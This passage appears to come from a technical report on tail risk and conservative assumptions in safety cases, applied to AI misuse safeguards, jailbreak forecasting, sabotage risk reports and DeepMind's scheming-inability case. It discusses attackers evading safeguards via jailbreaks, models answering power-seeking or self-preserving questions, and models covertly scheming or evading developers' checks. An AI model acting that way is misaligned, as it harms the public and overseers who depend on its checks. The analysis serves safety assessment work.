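Lam and Mottet tested the generalised Pareto fit against their convex bounds on samples of 200 values from a log-normal distribution. They estimated the probabilities of six tail intervals and repeated the experiment 100 times. The 95% intervals from the Pareto fit contained the true probability in only 37% to 62% of runs, depending on how far out the interval lay. The convex bound held in at least 94% of runs, but it was very loose far out in the tail. For the most distant interval, the true probability was about 1 in 290,000, and the average bound was 1 in 430. On Danish fire insurance claims, the convex bound on the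 expected payout of one contract was nearly nine times the upper limit from the Pareto fit. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit for getting the right order of magnitude and the convex bound for getting a limit that holds with high probability, which is what a safety case usually needs.

Language models can produce much larger samples, but tail shapes are still hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) scored the toxicity of one model's answers to 2,000 prompts, then repeated the test with random noise added to the model's input. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard test showed no problem with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.91 and 0.92, so the apparent effect of the noise disappeared. The high values of ξ were also misleading, because the toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1 and piled up near that limit,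 which distorted the fit. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates for all four models in the study were close to zero or slightly negative.

Blanchet and Murthy combine extreme value theory with the neighbourhoods described above. They use an extreme value model as the reference and show how much heavier the tail can be within a given distance of it. For the Rényi divergence of degree 2, the worst-case ξ is twice the reference value. A reference with ξ = 0.5 has a finite mean, but its worst case has ξ = 1, the threshold at which the mean becomes infinite.

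### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

In AI safety, these ideas apply most directly to the difference in scale between testing and deployment. A developer may test thousands of prompts before release, while users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the worst prompts in a large deployment from a much smaller test, even if no test prompt has caused a failure.

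They measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Most prompts that a model refuses would still produce a harmful answer occasionally if someone sent them often enough. Jones and colleagues call this probability p the elicitation probability, and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then assume that for the highest scores,

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

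This is an exponential tail, which amounts to fixing ξ at 0 in advance. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that one prompt in n would exceed.

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 100 million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answer.

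Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the setting where they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores did worse, underestimating the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

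The method also worked fairly well for other behaviours. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the least favourable system prompt, with an average error of 5 percentage points. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, 75% of their forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

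These results are good for an extrapolation, but they aren't an upper bound. A forecast that is too low about a third of the time would need a large margin before it could support a safety claim. The average error on the chemical and biological topics was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of those forecasts were off by less than one order, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

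*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two main ways the extrapolation can fail. The line may bend beyond the test data, or the test may lack a rare and much more dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million can break a model's safeguards, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. This is the same problem as the second cluster in the distribution of H, and no analysis of the common prompts can reveal it.

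Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate. In an artificial game where a model must protect a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. It is less clear whether such training would help with kinds of prompt that the developer hasn't thought of.

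Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers can break this assumption by adapting their prompts to the model. The forecasts also cover what a model produces, not how many people die as a result, so they could help estimate how often a model gives harmful help but can't bound H.

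Other methods avoid extrapolation by making rare failures more common in the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model, sample harmful answers from it, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. An answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of one. This yields the probability of harm for a given prompt without assuming a tail shape, but the assessor still has to know which prompts users will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods to the prompts as well, and estimates how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computation when prompts follow a chosen reference distribution.

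### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that having few quantiles is not the only cause of the problem with the mean. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he claims that uncertainty about the structure of a problem fattens the tail of the distribution, and that Bayesian learning from data doesn't remove the effect. His result became known as the dismal theorem.

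Let Z be the fall in the logarithm of people's consumption, so that consumption is multiplied by e^(−Z). Suppose the loss of welfare grows like e^(cZ) for some positive c, because each further loss hurts more when people have less left. If Z has a normal distribution with a known variance, extreme values are so improbable that the expected loss is finite. But if an analyst has to estimate the variance from n observations, starting with a standard prior that sets no upper limit on it, the predictions for Z follow Student's t-distribution, whose tail falls only as a power of Z. The exponential e^(cZ) grows faster than any power, so the expected loss is infinite. More observations make the tail fall faster, but the expected loss remains infinite for any finite n.

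If this result applied literally, society should pay almost any price to reduce the risk slightly. The economist William Nordhaus points out that even with a fat tail, the expected loss is finite if there is a largest possible loss. In the example above, an upper limit on the unknown variance would also make it finite. Another objection is that an infinite expected loss is useless for comparing policies. If a policy halves the probability of every extreme outcome but leaves the tail equally fat, the expected loss is infinite with or without the policy.

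These replies rule out an infinite expected loss, but they don't resolve Weitzman's underlying concern, which is about cases where prior knowledge can't put narrow enough limits on the possible damage. If the limit is very high, or if nobody can justify it, the expected loss is finite but its size depends mainly on that limit, as with the 400 million deaths in the invented example.

Deaths among people alive today are capped at the current population. If assessors also count the people who would never be born after human extinction, the cap could be thousands of times higher. The bound on the mean would rise in proportion, but the 15% bound on the probability that L exceeds 100 would stay the same.

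## When an assumption is conservative and when it only looks so

Whether an assumption is conservative depends on how it is used, though assessors often treat conservatism as a property of the assumption alone. Even an assumption that sounds grim can make a system look safer than it is. For example, capping deaths at 8 billion is safe for a claim about people alive today, but optimistic if the claim also counts people who would never be born.

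### What the word means

An assumption is conservative if, given the claim, the evidence and the rest of the model, it cannot make the stated risk lower than the true risk. Salako and Muhammad call conservatism "relative, not absolute" because changing any of these can make a conservative assumption optimistic.

An assumption is pessimistic if it describes a bad situation, such as a safeguard that never works, but it may still lower the stated risk. A result is robust if it changes little when the assumptions change. The 15% bound on the probability that L exceeds 100 is conservative but not robust, since assuming independence and log-normal distributions lowers it to 0.3%. A result can be robust without being conservative if all the assumptions the analyst tried are wrong in the same direction.

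Forecasters who avoid dramatic numbers sound conservative, but a low estimate of risk errs on the unsafe side.

Engineers often use a weaker definition of "conservative". *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide for British nuclear operators, defines a conservative result as one on the safe side of the best estimate. Its example is a radiation dose of 60 millisieverts where the best estimate is 15. This margin is enough only if the best estimate is roughly right. For an attack that nobody has attempted, the true value could be far more than four times the best estimate.

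### A pessimistic prior that backfires

Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a safeguard's failure probability is 0.0001, and want to claim that it is at most 0.001. They have to decide which failure probabilities to assign the remaining 10% to. The most pessimistic choice is to assign it all to a failure probability of 1, meaning that the safeguard always fails. The table shows how much of the doubt remains after tests with no failures.

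| Failure probability if the assessors are wrong | Doubt before testing | After 1 clean test | After 100 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always fails) | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.1% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| Just above 0.001 | 10% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 0.7% |

If assessors place all their doubt on the possibility that a safeguard always fails, a single passed test makes them certain of their claim. A safeguard with a failure rate just above the claimed limit would pass most tests, so doubt placed there remains after many passes. The worst prior in conservative Bayesian inference therefore puts the doubt just above the limit.

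*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) describes the same problem for the probability that a system fails on its next use. In one example, an assessor is 80% sure that this probability is at most 1 in 100,000. If the remaining 20% doubt is on a system that always fails, the upper bound before the first use is 20%. One success rules out "always fails", so an assessor who left the doubt on that case would then lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. The correct bound after one success is 5.6%, which comes from a prior that puts the 20% doubt on a failure probability of about 53%.

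The position of the doubt has to keep changing as successes accumulate. After 1,000 successes, the worst prior puts the doubt at a failure probability of about 1 in 900, which gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how to calculate this change.

Discarding evidence can also make an estimate less conservative. Suppose software fails a test, and the developers fix the fault and restart the count from zero. This looks strict because it discards the earlier successes, but it also discards the failure. Littlewood and Wright, cited by Salako and Muhammad, found it more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing. For the earlier claim about 46 uses, with a uniform prior and a failure in test 100, restarting requires 4,602 further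 tests, while keeping the record requires 9,129.

### Each claim has its own worst case

Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing the worst prior for one measure to calculate another. For autonomous vehicles, they used the prior that gives the highest expected death rate to calculate confidence in a limit on that rate, and then did the reverse. Both results were too optimistic.

After the safeguard passes 100 tests without a failure, the least favourable prior for the limit puts the 10% doubt just above 0.001, while the least favourable prior for the expected failure probability puts it at about 0.01.

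| Where the prior puts the doubt | Confidence in a limit of 0.001 | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.001 | 90.8% | 0.00018 |
| About 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.00049 |

Using the top row for both measures would understate the worst expected failure probability by a factor of 2.7. Using the bottom row for both would give 3.8% doubt about the limit instead of 9.2%. The two priors coincide only at about 1,150 tests. An assessor who reports several measures therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

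### Skilled attackers and the uplift from AI

The same problem arises when a safety case concerns uplift instead of absolute risk. The following figures are invented.

| Attackers | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| Moderately skilled | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Highly skilled | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at most 6 percentage points. To be careful, the assessors assume that all attackers belong to the most skilled of three groups. This assumption gives the highest absolute risk, 65%, but also the lowest uplift, because experts need the least help. The claim therefore appears to hold, although it is false for the other two groups.

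Any assumption that raises the baseline can have this effect. Subtracting the lowest chance without AI from the highest chance with it avoids the problem and gives 65 − 1 = 64 points. That bound is safe but very loose, because it compares an expert who has AI with a novice who doesn't. It is better to calculate the difference for each type of attacker and take the largest, which here is 25 points.

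An omission can also be conservative for one estimate and optimistic for another. Murray and colleagues set the "leak" term for unforeseen routes to zero, which can only lower the estimated absolute chance of success. But suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding by such a route, independently of the known ones, and AI doesn't change that chance. AI then matters only in the other 80% of cases, so the uplift for moderately skilled attackers is 20 percentage points instead of 25. In this case, omitting the leak is optimistic about the absolute risk but conservative about the uplift. If AI mainly helps attackers find new routes, omitting the leak could be optimistic about both.

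### Inputs that can push the risk either way

In the table above, uplift rises with skill and then falls. An analyst who tried only the lowest and highest skill levels would find 9 and 5 points and miss the 25 in between. Calculating bounds from the end points of each input's range works only if each input moves the output in one direction across its whole range.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a plant for radioactive liquid that heats itself, where the designers gave a tank four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. In operation the tank became too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils. A disused coil could have developed a leak and filled with radioactive liquid, which would have flowed out past the shielding when someone reopened the coil. A safety review found the hazard before it caused any unusual radiation. Assuming the highest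 heat load was cautious about overheating, but it helped to create a different hazard.

Favorable evidence can also either reduce or increase the amount of further evidence needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven many miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. The assessor is 80% sure that the vehicle will be at least as safe in the new city. At first, more death-free miles in the old city reduce the number needed in the new one. Beyond a certain point, the number needed rises without limit as the old mileage grows. This is because, under the worst prior, an extremely long record without a death suggests that the old city was exceptionally safe for the vehicle and that the new one is not. An assessor who rounded the old mileage down to be careful could therefore require too few miles in the new city.

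Salako and Muhammad found a similar reversal when they varied one boundary in their comparison of the uniform prior with the worst prior. Lowering the boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 reduced the number of clean tests needed from 46,861 to about 39,300, but lowering it further to 1 in 100,000 raised the number to 40,440. Moving the boundary also changes the probabilities of the intervals on either side, so the overall effect is hard to guess.

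### One optimistic assumption among several cautious ones

The nuclear guide describes a safety case for a building that had had two fires in ten years. The safety case assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years, on the grounds that the operators had since taken steps to prevent fires. The observed rate was 2,000 times as high. The guide also gives a separate example in which three inputs, each ten times worse than the best estimate, are multiplied together, which overstates the result by a factor of 1,000. If one safety case combined all four assumptions, and the observed fire rate were the best estimate, the final figure would be half of what it should be, even though three of the four assumptions were cautious.

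How much an assumption matters depends on how uncertain the input is, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2004 staff paper *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. Suppose the concentration of a chemical varies by a factor of 1,000, while people's breathing rates and lifespans vary by about 25%. Combining the mean concentration with 95th percentiles for everything else gives an exposure close to the mean, because the cautious values are applied to inputs that vary little.

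The optimistic assumption may also be part of the model's structure, where it is easier to overlook. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attacks on a system with an AI detector. A simple model treats the attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, but attackers learn from their failures. If the chance is 0.1% every time, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 9.5%. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 20 attempts, the probability is 46%. That is almost five times as high, so doubling two other inputs to be careful would not make up for the difference.

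Perhaps the most common hidden assumption is that the safety argument itself is correct. Bishop and colleagues consider a claim that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. An assessor is 99% sure that the argument for it is sound, and believes that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. The upper bound is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Proving an even lower failure probability would hardly change this bound unless it also reduced the 1% doubt.

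Assessors can also use the same margin more than once. The nuclear guide warns that people sometimes cite one cautious assumption in response to a series of new problems, until its margin is used up. A tenfold margin covers one unexpected problem that raises the risk fivefold, but not two, which together raise it 25-fold.

### Cautious inputs that compound

Making every input cautious can cause the opposite error, a result that is far too high. If the three inputs in the invented example are independent and log-normal, the product of their 95th percentiles is about the 99.7th percentile of L, because all three inputs are rarely that high at once.

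*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the EPA's guidance for cleaning up contaminated land combined so many cautious assumptions that the resulting clean-ups were far more protective than the agency intended. Its stated goal was that no more than 5–10% of the people exposed should face a risk above its limit. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, similarly finds large gaps between the 95th percentile of a calculated risk and the figure obtained by setting every input to its upper bound. One British nuclear operator routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate doses, which differed by a factor of around 200. When it reviewed the best estimates, it found that they already contained enough cautious assumptions to count as conservative.

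The EPA's staff replied that critics exaggerate how much high-end inputs compound. The critics say that combining two 95th-percentile inputs gives a result above the 99th percentile, and combining three gives one above the 99.9th. For independent log-normal inputs with equal spreads, the results are the 99.0th and 99.8th percentiles. The compounding is weaker if one input is much more uncertain than the others. The agency also combines high values for some inputs with average values for others. Its staff cite a 1994 National Research Council review that found little empirical evidence that the agency's estimates were markedly higher than a 95th or 99th percentile. But they concede that nobody can tell where in the plausible range an estimate lies without a detailed uncertainty analysis.

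Both sides' figures depend on how the inputs vary together. The next table applies three rules to the invented example. The first uses 95th percentiles for every input. The second, recommended by the nuclear guide, uses 95th percentiles for about two inputs and means for the rest. The third, recommended by Jamali, uses means for every input. The means come from the log-normal curves.

| Values used | Deaths a year | Percentile of L if inputs are independent | If they move together |
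|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the 95th percentile | 100 | 99.7th | 95th |
| S and H at the 95th percentile, N at its mean | 27 | 99.2th | 93rd |
| All three at their means | 6 | 98th | 89th |

If the inputs rise and fall together, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 95th percentile of the product, so the caution doesn't compound. If the assessors know only the quantiles, the product of 100 deaths could be as low as the 85th percentile. An assessor who replaces a cautious input with a milder one to prevent compounding is therefore assuming that the inputs are independent, and should defend that assumption.

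A high percentile can also lie below the mean. In an EPA example, 97 of 100 soil samples contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is 19.47 (the published text misplaces the decimal point). For a log-normal quantity, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. With independent inputs, L has a 95th percentile of 1 death a year and a mean of about 6. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* uses this fact to answer the charge that conservative assumptions compound. If each input's 95th percentile is below its mean, multiplying more of these percentiles together makes the result less conservative as an estimate of the product's mean.

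### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

Aven (2016), in *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, recommends abandoning conservative inputs. Analysts should instead use their best judgements, test how sensitive the results are, and state how strong the underlying knowledge is. His main reason is that decision-makers need to compare options. Suppose one safeguard would leave 2 expected deaths a decade and another 3. If the assessors multiply the first figure by 10 because they have little data, and the second by 2, the estimates become 20 and 6, and decision-makers choose the more dangerous safeguard.

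Excessive caution can also do direct harm. The nuclear guide points out that extra inspections expose maintenance workers to radiation in order to prevent an accident that may be much less likely than calculated. At one site, engineers overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed a lock to keep people out when fuel was present. During a check with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

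But a best estimate needs knowledge that is missing for catastrophic AI risk. The term is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the mean, the median or the most likely value. In the invented example, the mean of L is thousands of times its median even if the log-normal inputs are independent.

The National Academies' appendix adds that choosing a best estimate is also a value judgement, because it treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A traveller who doesn't know whether the airport queue will take 20 minutes or no time at all would allow more than the average, because missing a flight is worse than waiting.

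Conservative calculations are better suited to supporting a claim that a risk is below a limit. If the worst case meets the limit, the assessors don't need to know the true risk. If it doesn't, they know only that they can't support the claim. Aven's advice is stronger for choosing between options, provided that the analyst has enough evidence for a best estimate. The nuclear guide suggests calculating both a conservative estimate and a best estimate, and listing the optimistic assumptions next to the cautious ones.

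### A checking procedure

Suppose the assessors in the invented example claim that L has at most a 5% probability of exceeding 100 deaths a year. They call this claim conservative because assuming independent log-normal inputs gives a probability of 0.3%, well below 5%. A reviewer can check the claim in six steps.

1. State the claim exactly, including the output, the limit and the evidence. This claim is about the absolute risk, not the uplift, and about exceeding a level, not about the mean.
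2. Establish the direction of each input over its whole range. L rises with N, S and H throughout, so high values are the cautious ones. If an input changed direction or affected both halves of a difference, the reviewer would also have to try values inside its range.
3. Search all the distributions that fit the stated knowledge for a worse case. The agreed quantiles allow a probability of 15%, or 13% if the inputs are independent. The claim therefore depends on the log-normal shapes, which the assessors have to defend.
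4. Vary the inputs jointly. Raising one input from its median to its 95th percentile never brings L above 0.1, and raising two never brings it above 10. Raising all three brings it to 100. Changing one input at a time would have hidden this. If the log-normal inputs move together, the probability of exceeding 100 is 5%, which leaves no margin.
5. Find out how wrong an assumption must be before the conclusion changes. With independent inputs, the assessors could have underestimated S by a factor of 100 before the probability reached 5%. If every two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, a factor of about 7.5 is enough, and at 0.75 it takes less than 3. The reviewer can then ask whether errors of that size are plausible.
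6. Replace the tail and recalculate. Suppose H keeps its log-normal shape up to the 95th percentile, but the top 5% moves to 8 billion deaths. With independent inputs and a cap of 8 billion deaths a year, the probability that L exceeds 100 rises from 0.3% to about 5%. The mean rises from about 6 to more than 400,000, so the same model could not support a claim about expected deaths.

All six steps take the list of scenarios as given, so they can't reveal one that nobody included.

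## Checking conservative claims in AI safety cases and risk reports

Some published documents about AI systems contain formulas, so a reviewer can recalculate the result with other assumptions. Most only rate risks in words, but a reviewer can still ask whether each assumption overstates or understates the risk and what evidence supports it.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could argue that an AI assistant adds no more than a tolerable amount of expected harm. It covers attacks by novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The assistant's safeguards include filters, account bans and training to refuse harmful requests.

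The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. An "uplift model" then converts these times into harm. An attacker's chance of success depends on the time t they spend. It is p_none(t) without the assistant, p_pre(t) with an unprotected assistant and p_post(t) with a protected one. If there are a attempts a year, each success does an expected damage D, and f(t) is the probability density of the time that attackers are willing to spend, then

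uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt.

(The published formula for the risk without the assistant contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none.)

In this model, safeguards only delay attackers. Someone who sends Q requests per day to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days for r requests. Safeguards add an evasion time E(r), so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who persists long enough has the same chance of success as before, so safeguards prevent harm only if attackers give up first.

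Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative. Each assumption could also lead a developer to understate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | Some attacks may be quicker |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | The assistant may attract new attackers |
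| Attempts are independent | Attackers may copy a method that worked |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It may also make successful attacks more harmful |
| Attackers make the same requests as without safeguards, in the same order | They may find a route that avoids the blocked requests |
| Attackers gain nothing from extra requests on the same day | A few days of unlimited access may be enough |

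The evidence for all six, and for the estimates of a, D and the probability curves, is "expert assessment". That is enough for an example, but a real developer would have to show what the experts based their judgement on. The experts would also need to know whether a high or low estimate of each quantity is the cautious one. A high estimate of p_none makes the world look more dangerous but lowers the uplift, as with the skilled attackers in the last section.

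Some of the choices do err on the safe side. The red team's members are more competent than the average novice, and they may start with the easiest requests. They also lose nothing by submitting a wrong answer, whereas a real attacker would lose time acting on one.

Another choice is less clearly conservative. In normal use, the developer repairs newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request that defeat the safeguards) every 24 hours. In the test, the developer also repairs them after every three answered requests, which makes the tested safeguards stronger than the real ones. Clymer and colleagues call this conservative because experts judge that novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If an attacker could benefit from 30 a day, the test would understate the value of a working jailbreak by up to a factor of ten.

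To see how the result depends on the tail, suppose that no novice succeeds without the assistant, and that anyone who persists for a fixed time with the protected assistant does succeed. Experts state that half of all attempts last longer than one month and 5% last longer than six months. The table shows the share of attempts that succeed under three distributions with those quantiles, and the largest share that the quantiles allow. (These figures are invented. The Weibull distribution is a common choice for durations.)

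| Time needed | Weibull | Log-normal | Power law | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5% |
| 24 months | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% |

Doubling the time needed widens the gap between the first and last columns from a factor of ten to more than 500. Better safeguards therefore make the result depend more on how many attackers are extremely persistent, and nobody asked the experts to estimate this.

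The spread of evasion times also matters, because using only the average can underestimate the risk. Suppose an attack takes three months without safeguards. Half of the attackers find a jailbreak at once, and the other half need another 18 months, so the average delay is nine months. With the log-normal curve, a model that uses this average predicts that 1.1% of attempts succeed. The correct figure is about 8%, because almost all the successes come from the attackers who find a jailbreak at once. The uplift model can represent the spread, since E(r) is a random variable, but only if the developer keeps the full distribution when combining the red team's results.

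The weakest part of the claim is its dependence on D, the mean number of deaths per successful attack. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the log-normal curve for deaths per success has a mean of about 5,000, but its two quantiles and the cap of 8 billion are consistent with a mean of 400 million. The uplift is proportional to D, so it could be 80,000 times as high. A claim about the number of successful attacks would avoid this problem but be less informative about harm.

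Clymer and colleagues also simulate a new jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months later, and the developer plans to react within one month. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak brought in more attackers, the developer would have less time. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too long for an attack that takes only days, and they describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

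### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The AI developer Anthropic assesses the risk that its own models will sabotage the organisations that use them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later raised this to "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

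None of these ratings is a number, so a reviewer can't recalculate them with a heavier tail. But the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) found strong reassurance against sabotage that requires a long, reliable and undetected effort, and less against harm from a single action, so its evidence is weakest for any catastrophe that one action could cause.

Claim 3 of the eight main claims in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment that is present across many situations but unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four findings, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. Each finding alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they fail for different reasons, but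 all four depend to some extent on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading Anthropic's checks.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much dependence between the findings could matter. Suppose a reader initially gives severe misalignment a probability of 5%, and each of the four findings is five times as likely without misalignment as with it. If the findings are independent, they reduce the probability to about 1 in 12,000. If there is instead a 10% chance that a misaligned model would be covert enough to produce all four findings anyway, the probability falls only to about 1 in 190.

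To judge claims 2 and 4, that the expected harm from other kinds of misalignment is low, a reader would need to know the largest loss Anthropic considered. Any error in claim 7, that the list of threats is sufficient, would make the risk look lower than it is.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these documents. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on the model Claude Opus 4.6 generally clearly presented, with room for more analysis. It was more critical of the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) pointed out that surveys like the one Anthropic used rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before automating it fully.

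That case soon became the main point of dispute. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR thought the public wording understated the acceleration. It calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

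METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but disputes that the models were below the early warning threshold, because it is plausible that they had already crossed it. A claim to be below a threshold needs an upper limit below it, and a central estimate of slightly less than 2, with a real chance of more than 2, doesn't provide one.

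METR also made its own measurement in the autumn, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis added about as much uncertainty as sampling error. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7 and the interval becomes 1.4 to 2.4, which places the threshold between the central estimate and the upper limit.

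On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models. If crossing the threshold triggers precautions, this basis is the conservative choice because the precautions start sooner. Faster progress also means that any risk assessment goes out of date sooner. If capabilities improve twice as fast, an assessment meant to last six months has to cover what used to be a year of progress.

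Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, though they could still publish their main conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but removed nothing from it.

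An assumption can also fail because people don't do what the safety case describes. Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards stay in place, and cite the developer's own commitments as evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a lapse Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, but a calculation that assumed working filters would have left it out.

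### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. To be cautious, the company didn't assume that the model's goals are good. It claimed that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. The company then used tests to argue that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

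Six reviewers spent about one day a week on this case for three months. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise its clear structure and the decision to publish it, but found that it lacked much of what they needed:

- a definition of severe harm, for which the reviewers substituted their own (losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident)
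- a description of the system, such as whether it includes tools and long-term memory
- a description of its use, since "internal deployment" could mean one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- an analysis of the ways in which harm could occur
- a statement of how long the case remains valid, although developers are actively improving some of the abilities that it claims are missing

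The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though this is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but they show that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do this much damage, so a scheming AI might need only one such opportunity.

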